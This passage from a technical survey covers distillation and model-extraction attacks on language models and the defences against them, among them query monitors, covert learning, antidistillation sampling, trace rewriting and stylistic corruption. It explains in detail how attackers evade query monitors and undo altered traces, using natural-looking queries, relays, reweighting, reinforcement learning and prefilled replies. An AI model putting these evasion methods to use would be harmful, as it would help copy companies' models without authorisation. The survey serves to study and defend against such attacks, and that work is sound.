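Detection also depends on where the attacker's queries come from when the target is a language model. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* reports that detectors caught an attack that generates its own questions but missed one that draws them from a fixed pool. Real users' requests to chatbots made up 80% of that pool. The attack they caught began with three questions and expanded them into 498 questions from templates and 499 follow-ups. Three detectors judged the queries in batches of 50.

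| Detector | Pool batches flagged | Generated batches flagged | Customers' batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

According to the benchmark, this happens because these detectors respond to the distribution of the queries and cannot observe the attacker's intent. Both attacks had the same purpose, but only one used unusual queries.

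The test was small, with 20 batches per attack and four batches from customers. PRADA's false-alarm rate of 25% means it flagged one customer batch, and a detector that flagged none of the four could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 53% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Asking ordinary questions also did not clearly lead to a worse copy. With the models from the detection tests, the copy trained on pool questions averaged 57.6% accuracy over six tasks, against 63.3% for the one trained on generated questions. With another pair of models, the copy trained on pool questions did better, at 61.1% against 59.1%.

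### Queries that only look random

All these detectors work by finding a difference between $P$ and $Q$. In 2023, Ari Karchmer proved that for some models, $P$ and $Q$ can differ in a way that no efficient detector can find.

The theorem is about *observational defences*, which decide from the distribution of a client's queries whether the client is an attacker. Such a defence is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. A defence with both properties could offer provable security, because it would force attackers to query like honest clients, and copying the model would then be as hard as learning it from random examples. For some kinds of model, researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn the model from such examples.

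*Covert learning*, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021, undermines this plan. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) explains that a covert learner chooses queries whose answers let it learn the model, while an observer who sees every query and answer can't efficiently tell them from random examples. Formally, an efficient simulator that has only random examples can produce fake records of the learner's queries and answers that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from real ones.

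Suppose an efficient defence accepts clients who send random inputs, as completeness requires. If it rejected the covert learner noticeably more often than those clients, it would efficiently distinguish the learner's queries from random ones, which the definition of a covert learner rules out. So it accepts the learner too, and the learner copies the model, which means the defence is not sound.

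The disguise depends on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. Someone holds a secret string of $n$ bits and publishes many random strings of the same length. Next to each string, they write whether it and the secret both have a 1 in an odd or even number of positions, but they give the wrong answer with some fixed probability below one half. The task is to find the secret. If every answer is right, about $n$ examples are enough, because each one gives a linear equation in the secret's bits. Solving the equations means adding them together, so when some answers are wrong, the errors build up. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the sum of ten equations is right only 55% of the time.

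Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can find the secret. Karchmer's theorem uses a stronger version of this assumption, which also rules out some algorithms slower than polynomial time. The noisy answers look like random bits to anyone without the secret, and a covert learner can use these answers to disguise its queries.

Under this assumption, no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf holding the answer, and its size is the number of leaves. According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), it is unknown whether such trees can be learned efficiently from uniformly random inputs. If they can, an attacker doesn't need to disguise its queries, because it can send random inputs like anyone else.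 Anand and colleagues note more generally that covert learning is only meaningful where learning from random examples is hard.

Karchmer also extended covert learning to inputs whose features are independent but not uniformly distributed. That result covers only models that depend on a logarithmic number of features, which would be about 10 if there are 1,000 features in total.

Little of this applies to the neural networks that companies sell. Some networks compute small decision trees, so the theorem rules out a defence that is complete and sound for every network. But it gives no covert way to copy a particular image classifier or language model, whose customers don't send random strings of bits. An attack that is efficient in theory may also need far more queries than anyone could send in practice. The theorem covers only defences that examine queries, so a company can still use payment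 details or internet addresses to look for attackers.

### Campaigns through thousands of accounts

Companies relied on such evidence in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Mei and colleagues had expected the number of accounts required to discourage attackers, but it evidently did not stop these companies.

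Some of the evidence Anthropic describes came from the queries themselves, such as variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. To identify the companies, however, Anthropic used internet addresses, other technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other firms that had seen the same activity. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times.

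Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including further distillation. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, summarises the report's largest case, in which more than 3,500 accounts were used for more than 151 million exchanges in three months, or several hundred per account per day. Anthropic could link the accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. Khilar also cites a Google report of a campaign with more than 100,000 prompts.

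In the same month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to MeriTalk, they accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

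### What the queries alone can reveal

Khilar asks what a company can still find out if attackers remove everything that links their accounts except the questions. The monitor looks at all accounts over a week and should raise a false alarm in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks without a campaign. (Earlier sections used $\alpha$ for the copy's fitting error.)

Ordinary users also act in groups. Students with the same homework ask similar questions, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. Suppose that in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, some such group sends queries with exactly the same joint distribution as the campaign's, independently of the other traffic. Let $\beta$ be the probability of an alarm when queries like these arrive. The monitor sees only queries, so $\beta$ is the same whoever sent them. It therefore raises false alarms in at least a fraction $\pi\beta$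 of weeks without a campaign. This can't exceed $\alpha$, so

$$\beta\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks and such a group appears in 20% of weeks, the monitor catches the campaign at most 5% of the time. If such a group appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, the bound is above 100%, so it sets no limit.

An attacker usually wants more of some queries than ordinary users send, so its traffic won't match theirs exactly. Let $p$ be the share of useful queries in ordinary traffic and $c$ the larger share in the campaign. Khilar shows that the least detectable campaign differs from ordinary traffic only in this proportion. Each query then gives a monitor evidence worth, on average,

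$$d(c\,\|\,p)=c\ln\frac{c}{p}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p},$$

which is the relative entropy between the two proportions. Even a monitor that already knows which accounts to watch needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)/d$ queries on average.

In the chat data that Khilar used, 1.48% of queries were about mathematics, the useful category. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a campaign becomes detectable after about 5,500 queries if 2% of its queries are about mathematics, and after about three if 50% are.

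For $c$ close to $p$, $d$ is approximately $(c-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$. Setting $n$ queries' worth of evidence equal to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ gives the number of useful queries that an attacker can add to the $pn$ that ordinary traffic would contain:

$$n(c-p)\approx\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)} .$$

A campaign of 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks would contain about 291 maths queries at the ordinary rate. The attacker could add only about 51 more before the campaign stood out from ordinary use, and sending four times as many queries overall would only double that number.

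### Searching for the group

In practice, a defender doesn't know which accounts to watch, and finding them is much harder than one would expect from these figures. Khilar tested several monitors on WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar developed the monitors on about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, fixed every setting, and then ran the final test once on data from 17 later weeks. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts, each sending about as many queries as an ordinary user.

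The monitors summarize each account's questions as a list of numbers that describes how its topics deviate from the previous month's traffic. They then take the dot product of the lists for every pair of accounts to see which accounts deviate in the same direction. An early version of the monitor also included each account's product with itself, so one enthusiast could hide a campaign. For example, if a chess enthusiast's list is $(0, 9)$ and two colluding accounts both have $(2, 0)$, the enthusiast's product with itself is 81, while the products among the colluders are only 4.

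The improved version, *hollowed selection*, leaves out those products and scales every list to the same length. The enthusiast then drops out, and the only product left is the one between the colluders' lists, which is 1. If the colluders mix in ordinary questions and their lists shrink to $(1, 0)$, the product is still 1.

Both versions score the group they find and raise an alarm if the score is higher than in nearly all past weeks. The table shows how often they raised an alarm in the final test.

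| Traffic added to the week | Early version | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a maths training set | 86% | 100% |
| Half those questions, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' prompts with extra maths | 0% | 4% |
| Random real prompts | 0% | 0% |
| A maths benchmark sent from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |

False alarms occurred in about 2% of weeks, twice the intended rate. In the earlier data, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns. The third row shows a campaign that was 50% maths. A monitor with information about the accounts could have detected it after about three queries.

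The last row represents a customer testing the model before buying it. The monitor flagged this customer as often as it flagged the copier. The benchmark for language-model defences showed the same problem. Khilar therefore recommends that a person review each alarm before the company acts on it.

The simulated campaigns were also far easier to find than real ones would be. Colluders made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 colluding accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that reliably detected campaigns while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. The tests also covered few weeks, and a perfect record over 17 weeks is compatible with a true detection rate of 84%.

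Because the alarm threshold is based on past weeks, a campaign already running in those weeks raises the threshold. When Khilar simulated a campaign that had grown slowly during those weeks, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection and from 80% to 2% for the early version.

The method did better when combined with other evidence. In one test, Khilar assumed that the company had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, for instance through payment details, and the monitor then recovered 96–100% of all the campaign's accounts. The test also assumed that the company knew the campaign's size and had an ideal threshold.

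### What avoiding detection cost the copy

Khilar also measured how much a copy learned from each campaign. The copy was a language model with 360 million parameters that, before training, solved 3.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Its score rose by 10.4 points after training on 3,000 questions and answers from the maths training set, but by only 2.2 points after training on 3,000 real users' prompts with extra maths.

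In the most successful campaign that escaped every monitor, another model rewrote maths problems in the style of WildChat users, and Khilar selected a sample that resembled real WildChat questions. This raised the score by 4.4 points, or 42% of the gain from the detectable campaign. The attacker struggled to find enough questions that were both useful and typical of real users, and this campaign contained only 151 distinct ones.

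The 42% is a rough figure because it comes from one small model, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign. The copy also learned from answers already in the datasets instead of from a live model. The test used 400 problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 problems, and one run's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Natural-looking prompts were also no disadvantage when the copy already had the skill and only needed to learn how to present its answers. A slightly larger model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts, gained no more from 900, and did as well with natural-looking prompts. Many real attackers start with capable models, so this case may be more relevant to them.

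Detection can also come too late. A campaign sending 1,640 queries a week had already collected enough answers for a gain of about 8.8 points when the monitor caught it in its first week.

### Relayed questions

Some attackers have plenty of realistic questions because they resell access to the model and forward their customers' requests. Anthropic's February report describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Khilar cites a case from the September report in which a relay forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is about six requests per account per day, a rate that would raise little suspicion.

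If a relay stores the answers and trains a model on them, $P$ is the distribution of real people's questions. If two resellers forward the same questions and only one keeps the answers, no monitor that sees only the questions can tell them apart. This attacker doesn't have to give up useful queries to look ordinary. If the service answers everyone alike, the error of a well-fitted copy then stays close to the fidelity budget, by Theorem 1.

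A relay's traffic may still differ from the traffic of the company's own customers. Its users may live where the company doesn't sell and ask about different things, though they are probably the people a rival would most like to serve. One account may also carry several people's conversations, a mix that a single user wouldn't produce. Khilar didn't simulate relays and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

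Khilar suggests that a company could also test suspicious accounts by slowing them down at random times and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. The US advisory describes campaigns that switch automatically to another route when one fails, which is the behaviour this test is meant to detect. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it took twelve weeks and also raised an alarm in 82–98% of trials with an honest team that had its own backup accounts.

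## Language models: altered answers to ordinary prompts

Many defences for image classifiers rely on attackers sending unusual images, but attackers and customers often send a language model the same kinds of prompt. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a proof. A mathematician might need the proof for research and an attacker might want it as training data, and leaving out steps would hurt both.

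In most of the tests below, the attacker's questions come from the same collections of maths problems as the questions used to judge the copy, so $P$ and $Q$ are essentially the same. By Theorem 1, a copy that reproduced the released model's answers perfectly would then be about as good as the service that customers get. (Language models choose their answers partly at random, but the argument still works if we compare distributions of answers instead of single answers.)

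The defender therefore needs a different gap, between how useful an answer is to a reader and how useful it is as training data. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Some customers read only the final answer, while a copy learns from the whole trace. If the defender can make the trace bad training data and keep the final answer right, the change may harm the copy more than it harms those customers.

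Like MISLEADER, such a defence works only if the copy fits its training data imperfectly. A small model trained on a few thousand traces learns some features of the text and misses others, and the defender hopes it learns the wrong ones. The harm to customers is also easy to underestimate, because final answers can stay correct while the reasoning gets worse. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that unnatural traces make imitation harder but also make the model less useful to legitimate users.

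### Antidistillation sampling

A language model writes one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes these probabilities to favour tokens that would make a copy worse if it trained on them.

As in prediction poisoning, the defender uses a stand-in for the attacker's model, here called the proxy student, with weights $\theta$. A loss $\ell(\theta)$ measures how badly the proxy does on some task, such as maths problems. Suppose the proxy took one training step on a candidate token $x$. Its weights would move by $\eta\nabla\log p_\theta(x)$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability it gives to $x$ after the text so far, and its loss would change by

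$$\Delta(x)=\ell\bigl(\theta+\eta\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\bigr)-\ell(\theta).$$

A positive $\Delta(x)$ means that training on $x$ makes the proxy worse. The released model draws its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(\tfrac1\tau\log p_f(x)+\lambda\,\Delta(x)\Bigr),$$

where $p_f$ is the true model's probability, $\tau$ is the usual temperature setting that controls how random the text is, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence.

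Computing $\Delta$ directly would be far too slow, because each of the many thousands of possible tokens would need its own gradient and its own evaluation of the loss. For a small step, however, $\Delta(x)/\eta$ is approximately the inner product of $\nabla\ell(\theta)$ and $\nabla\log p_\theta(x)$. That inner product is also the rate at which $\log p_\theta(x)$ changes when the weights move in the direction $\nabla\ell(\theta)$. Savani and colleagues therefore replace $\Delta$ with

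$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\nu\nabla\ell(\theta)}(x)-\log p_\theta(x)}{\nu}$$

for some small $\nu$. The defender computes $\nabla\ell(\theta)$ once and stores a second version of the proxy that is slightly worse at the task. At each step it runs both versions and favours the tokens that the worse one finds more likely.

For example, suppose the true model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With $\tau = 1$, the new probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. The calculation resembles BODAME's unrolled training, but with only one step and a proxy in place of the attacker's network.

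Savani and colleagues protected a 7-billion-parameter model using a 3-billion-parameter proxy, and tested the defence on a student from a different model family. The test problems came from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. The protected model could keep 70% accuracy while students trained on its traces did worse than before training. Raising the temperature instead, until the traces were equally harmful to students, cut the model's accuracy to 20%.

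The traces show the damage. When the teacher's accuracy was about 71%, the reply to one problem about a painter's sales repeated the word "fiber" and then contained an apology for not being designed to help with sales calculations, before solving the problem correctly. That would satisfy a customer who needed only the number, but one who wanted to check the reasoning might not trust it.

### Rewriting the trace afterwards

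In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the model write its trace normally, then have a second language model rewrite it before the customer sees it. They instruct this second model to make the trace less useful for training but keep the answer correct.

The defender finds a good instruction by trial and error. A language model proposes several instructions, and the defender trains proxy students on traces rewritten under each one. An instruction's score is the accuracy those students lose compared with students trained on the original traces. The defender then gives the language model the earlier instructions with their scores, and it proposes new ones. This worked better than methods that used gradients to alter the text.

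With the best instruction, student accuracy fell below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a drop of up to 61%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The rewriting model was much larger, with 120 billion parameters compared with the teacher's 7 billion. A company protecting its best model would have no stronger one to correct its answers, so it shouldn't expect the same gain.

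Ma and colleagues also tested two attackers who respond to the defence. One paraphrased the traces before training on them, and the other gave more weight to the informative steps. Both produced worse students than an attacker who simply trained on the rewritten traces.

Allouah and colleagues later examined the GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published and found that rewriting had cut the median length of a trace from 240 words to 2. Of the rewritten traces, 72% had five words or fewer, which left an attacker little or no reasoning to paraphrase. Allouah and colleagues also trained a student on questions and final answers alone. It solved only 3.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 52–55% for students trained on traces from commercial models. These results suggest a simpler explanation for the effect, which is that trace rewriting, on these data, works mainly by withholding the reasoning.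 Customers lose that reasoning too.

### The distillation game

Both defences assume that the student gives every trace equal weight in training. Allouah and colleagues consider a student who gives more weight to the better traces. They model this as a game between a defender with a limited budget for changing its answers and a student with a limited budget for reweighting them.

Let $f(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the true model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $g(y\mid x)$ be the same for the released model. Let $\tilde g(y\mid x)$ be the mix of answers the student effectively trains on after reweighting, and let $v(x,y)$ be the value of an answer as training data. The game is

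$$\min_{g:\ \mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)\le\varepsilon}\ \ \max_{\tilde g:\ \mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(\tilde g\,\|\,g)\le\rho}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\tilde g}\,[\,v(x,y)\,],$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)=\sum_y g(y)\ln\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}$ is the relative entropy used earlier for monitoring. The fidelity budget $\varepsilon$ now limits how far the released answers may move from the true model's in this sense. The student's budget is $\rho$, and a student with $\rho = 0$ is passive, meaning that it trains on the answers as they come.

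Each side's best response has a simple form if we hold the other side fixed:

$$\tilde g(y\mid x)\propto g(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)},\qquad g(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)} .$$

The student makes valuable answers exponentially more important, while the defender makes them exponentially rarer. When the budgets are binding, $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are set so that the budgets are used up exactly.

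The student can only reweight answers that the service has released. If $g(y)$ is zero and $\tilde g(y)$ is not, $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde g\,\|\,g)$ is infinite, which exceeds any finite budget. This is a support condition like the one in Theorem 1, but on answers instead of inputs.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, a full worked solution with a training value of 1 and a bare result with a value of 0. The true model gives each half the time, so a passive student gets an average value of 0.5. With $\lambda=\ln 4$, the defender divides the worked solution's weight by four. The service then gives the worked solution 20% of the time and the bare result 80% of the time, which costs

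$$0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.5}+0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.5}\approx 0.19$$

of the fidelity budget. A passive student's average value falls to 0.2. A student who counts each worked solution four times gets back to an even mix and an average of 0.5, using $\rho\approx0.22$. With the same $\rho$ and no defence, the student could have reached 0.82, so the defence still does some good.

If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the defender can stop giving the worked solution altogether. The student's value is then zero however large $\rho$ is, but no customer gets a worked solution.

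The example leaves out one drawback of reweighting. Out of 100 answers, the student now has about 20 worked solutions to learn from instead of 50, and counting each one four times doesn't add new examples.

### What adaptive students recover

To use the game in practice, the defender needs an estimate of $v$. One option is the effect of a training step on a proxy's loss, and the defender's best response is then essentially antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper estimate, $\log f(y\mid x)-\log s(y\mid x)$, where $s$ is a small proxy model. An answer scores highly if the true model finds it much more likely than the proxy does. The best response is then

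$$g(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)^{1-\gamma}\,s(y\mid x)^{\gamma},$$

which they call a *product of experts*. They apply it token by token. With $\gamma=0.65$ and two possible tokens, a token with a probability of 90% under the true model and 30% under the proxy gets a probability of about 55%.

They tested both defences with the same teacher, proxy and student models that Savani and colleagues used. The adaptive student estimated each trace's value from its effect on a loss and weighted the trace accordingly, without sending any new queries.

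| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

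Against antidistillation sampling, adaptive students were about 50% more accurate than passive ones, in relative terms, on both tests. Against the product of experts, they gained 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. The MATH results are noisier because the three training runs averaged for each figure differed more from one another.

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 5 points. It lowered a passive student's accuracy by 23 points, but an adaptive student's by only about 5. Against the adaptive student, the company therefore lost roughly as much accuracy in its own model as it removed from the copy. These figures may overstate how well the defences work, because the adaptive student only reweighted the traces it already had, and a real attacker could do more.

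The product of experts also left the reasoning easier to follow than antidistillation sampling did. A language model graded how well a reader could check each step, and more traces from the product of experts scored highly. On a sample of 30 traces, the model's grades agreed well with a person's. The product of experts was also less sensitive to the choice of proxy. When Allouah and colleagues halved the proxy's size without changing the strength of the defence, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21% with antidistillation sampling but only to 78% with the product of experts.

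### Query budget, data budget and interface

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that it makes no sense to call a distillation defence effective without saying what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by its query budget (the number of requests it can send), its data budget (the number of different prompts it has) and its interface. The interface is everything the service lets a user control or see, such as settings, token probabilities, or the option to write the first words of the model's reply.

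Published tests usually set the budget for distinct prompts equal to the budget for total queries, so the attacker sends each prompt once. But good new prompts are hard to find, while resending an old one costs only the price of a query.

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 GSM8K prompts, at strengths where the teacher's accuracy stayed at or above 70%. They held the data budget fixed and varied the query budget and one feature of the interface.

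With one query per prompt, simple clean-up of the collected text raised the student above its accuracy before distillation at every strength tested. Savani and colleagues had reported that the stronger settings left the student below that accuracy. With two queries per prompt, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five strengths.

Stronger settings make the teacher wrong more often, so customers have to ask again more often. Libon and colleagues therefore gave the attacker as many queries as a customer would need, on average, to get a correct answer. If each attempt succeeded 70% of the time, that would be about 1.4 queries per prompt. With that many queries, the student recovered almost completely at the higher strengths. A defence that works by making answers less reliable therefore gives an attacker good reason to send more queries, and the company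 has less reason to find them suspicious because customers send more too.

When the attacker could also set the first token of each reply, student accuracy rose by about another 5 points, and at the higher query budgets the defence had almost no effect at any of the five strengths. Some companies offer this option, but Anthropic removed it from its Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

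All of these results come from maths problems with known answers, where an attacker can easily tell a right reply from a wrong one. Extra queries might help less on open-ended questions.

### Students that keep training

An attacker can also keep training the copy after distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Javaheri and colleagues applied this to students trained on antidistillation-sampled traces. At settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%, the defence hurt the student at first, but after reinforcement learning the student did almost as well as one trained on clean traces. The damage lasted only at a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 86%, and no company could sell a model with that large a loss.

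The student in that test had only half a billion parameters, so larger copies might behave differently. But the result makes sense, because the student only has to learn enough from the traces to solve some problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning can then make it more reliable.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the full reasoning of their models and show customers a summary. Javaheri and colleagues found that these summaries still reveal a lot, because after reinforcement learning, student models trained on summaries and final answers did about as well as those trained on the full reasoning. The researchers see more promise in examining many related queries together and in refusing requests in a few sensitive areas, such as cybersecurity.

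### Defences built for attackers who look closely

Some newer defences assume that the attacker will inspect its data. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, note that garbled text is easy to detect, so an attacker can filter it out or ask again. In their max-min formulation, the defender chooses the altered traces, and the attacker then picks the best training method from a set. This formulation comes closer to protecting against every attacker than BODAME's, which fixes the attacker's method. They also require the altered traces to stay statistically close to the originals.

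Their defence, TARS, is a heuristic and doesn't solve that max-min problem. It deletes a few sentences from each finished trace. Certain parts of a language model repeatedly refer back to a few earlier sentences, often ones that state a plan or express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". TARS finds these sentences and removes the ones that add no facts or calculations, so the final answer doesn't change.

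The method assumes that a student comes to rely on the same sentences as its teacher. Hartman and colleagues found some support for this on maths traces, where the average overlap between the teacher's and student's five most influential sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.41 after distillation, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that TARS consistently hindered distillation for two teachers and four students, and prove limits on how easily an attacker could detect the deletions.

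Besides detecting altered traces, an attacker might try to undo the changes. Javaheri and colleagues argue that if an altered trace still carries the meaning of the original, an attacker can probably reconstruct something equally useful. That argument applies to any defence that keeps the trace informative for readers, including the one in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), which rewrites traces in a form that people can still follow. Ma and colleagues judged that defence's effect on student models to be limited.

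*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) makes altered traces more pleasant to read by editing a trace's structure after the model has found its answer. When a language model graded how natural the edited traces were, the scores fell by at most 6.2%, compared with 27–47% for antidistillation sampling. This grading measures what customers lose but doesn't test the defence against an attacker.

### Stylistic corruption

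*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, November 2026) combines altered answers with detection. It assumes that the company can already flag suspicious users. The company answers flagged users in a style that is bad for training, while ordinary customers get normal answers to the same prompts.

The service picks one of four styles for each request, so that the attacker doesn't see a single consistent pattern. The model may think aloud informally, start with an irrelevant digression, follow a wrong approach before correcting itself, or use dense technical jargon.

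To produce a style, the defender collects 200 pairs of normal and styled answers to the same questions and records the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it writes. The average difference between the styled and the normal activations gives a direction $\hat v$, scaled to length 1. When a flagged user sends a prompt, the service changes the activations $a$ in chosen layers to

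$$a+\alpha\,\|a\|\,\hat v .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the change is 5% of the activations' length. The method needs no proxy student and adds almost no time per token. In a small timing test, answers took 18% longer overall, partly because they contained more words.

Students trained on the styled answers scored roughly 6–12% lower on two maths tests, while the teacher's accuracy changed little. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. Single styles sometimes did far more harm, and digressions alone lowered one student's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%. Repetition loops appeared in 0.5% of the styled answers, compared with 10.4% of the answers produced by antidistillation sampling. After removing the visibly broken answers, Ngo and Chattopadhyay found the two defences harmed students about equally.

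Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested two attackers who try to clean up the answers. The first used an older paraphrasing model to replace words and reorder sentences, and students trained on the results stayed about as weak as before. The second used a capable language model to rewrite each answer in a plain style, which removed most of the protection. After rewriting, some of the most harmful styles became better training data than the others, because those answers were longer and more detailed. They therefore present the defence as a way to raise an attacker's costs.

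The defence also depends heavily on how many of the attacker's queries the detector catches. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered a portion of the training answers, the student was clearly worse only if that portion was at least 75%. At 50% or less, it did about as well as a student trained on normal answers. A company that flagged half of a campaign's queries would therefore gain almost nothing from altering those answers.
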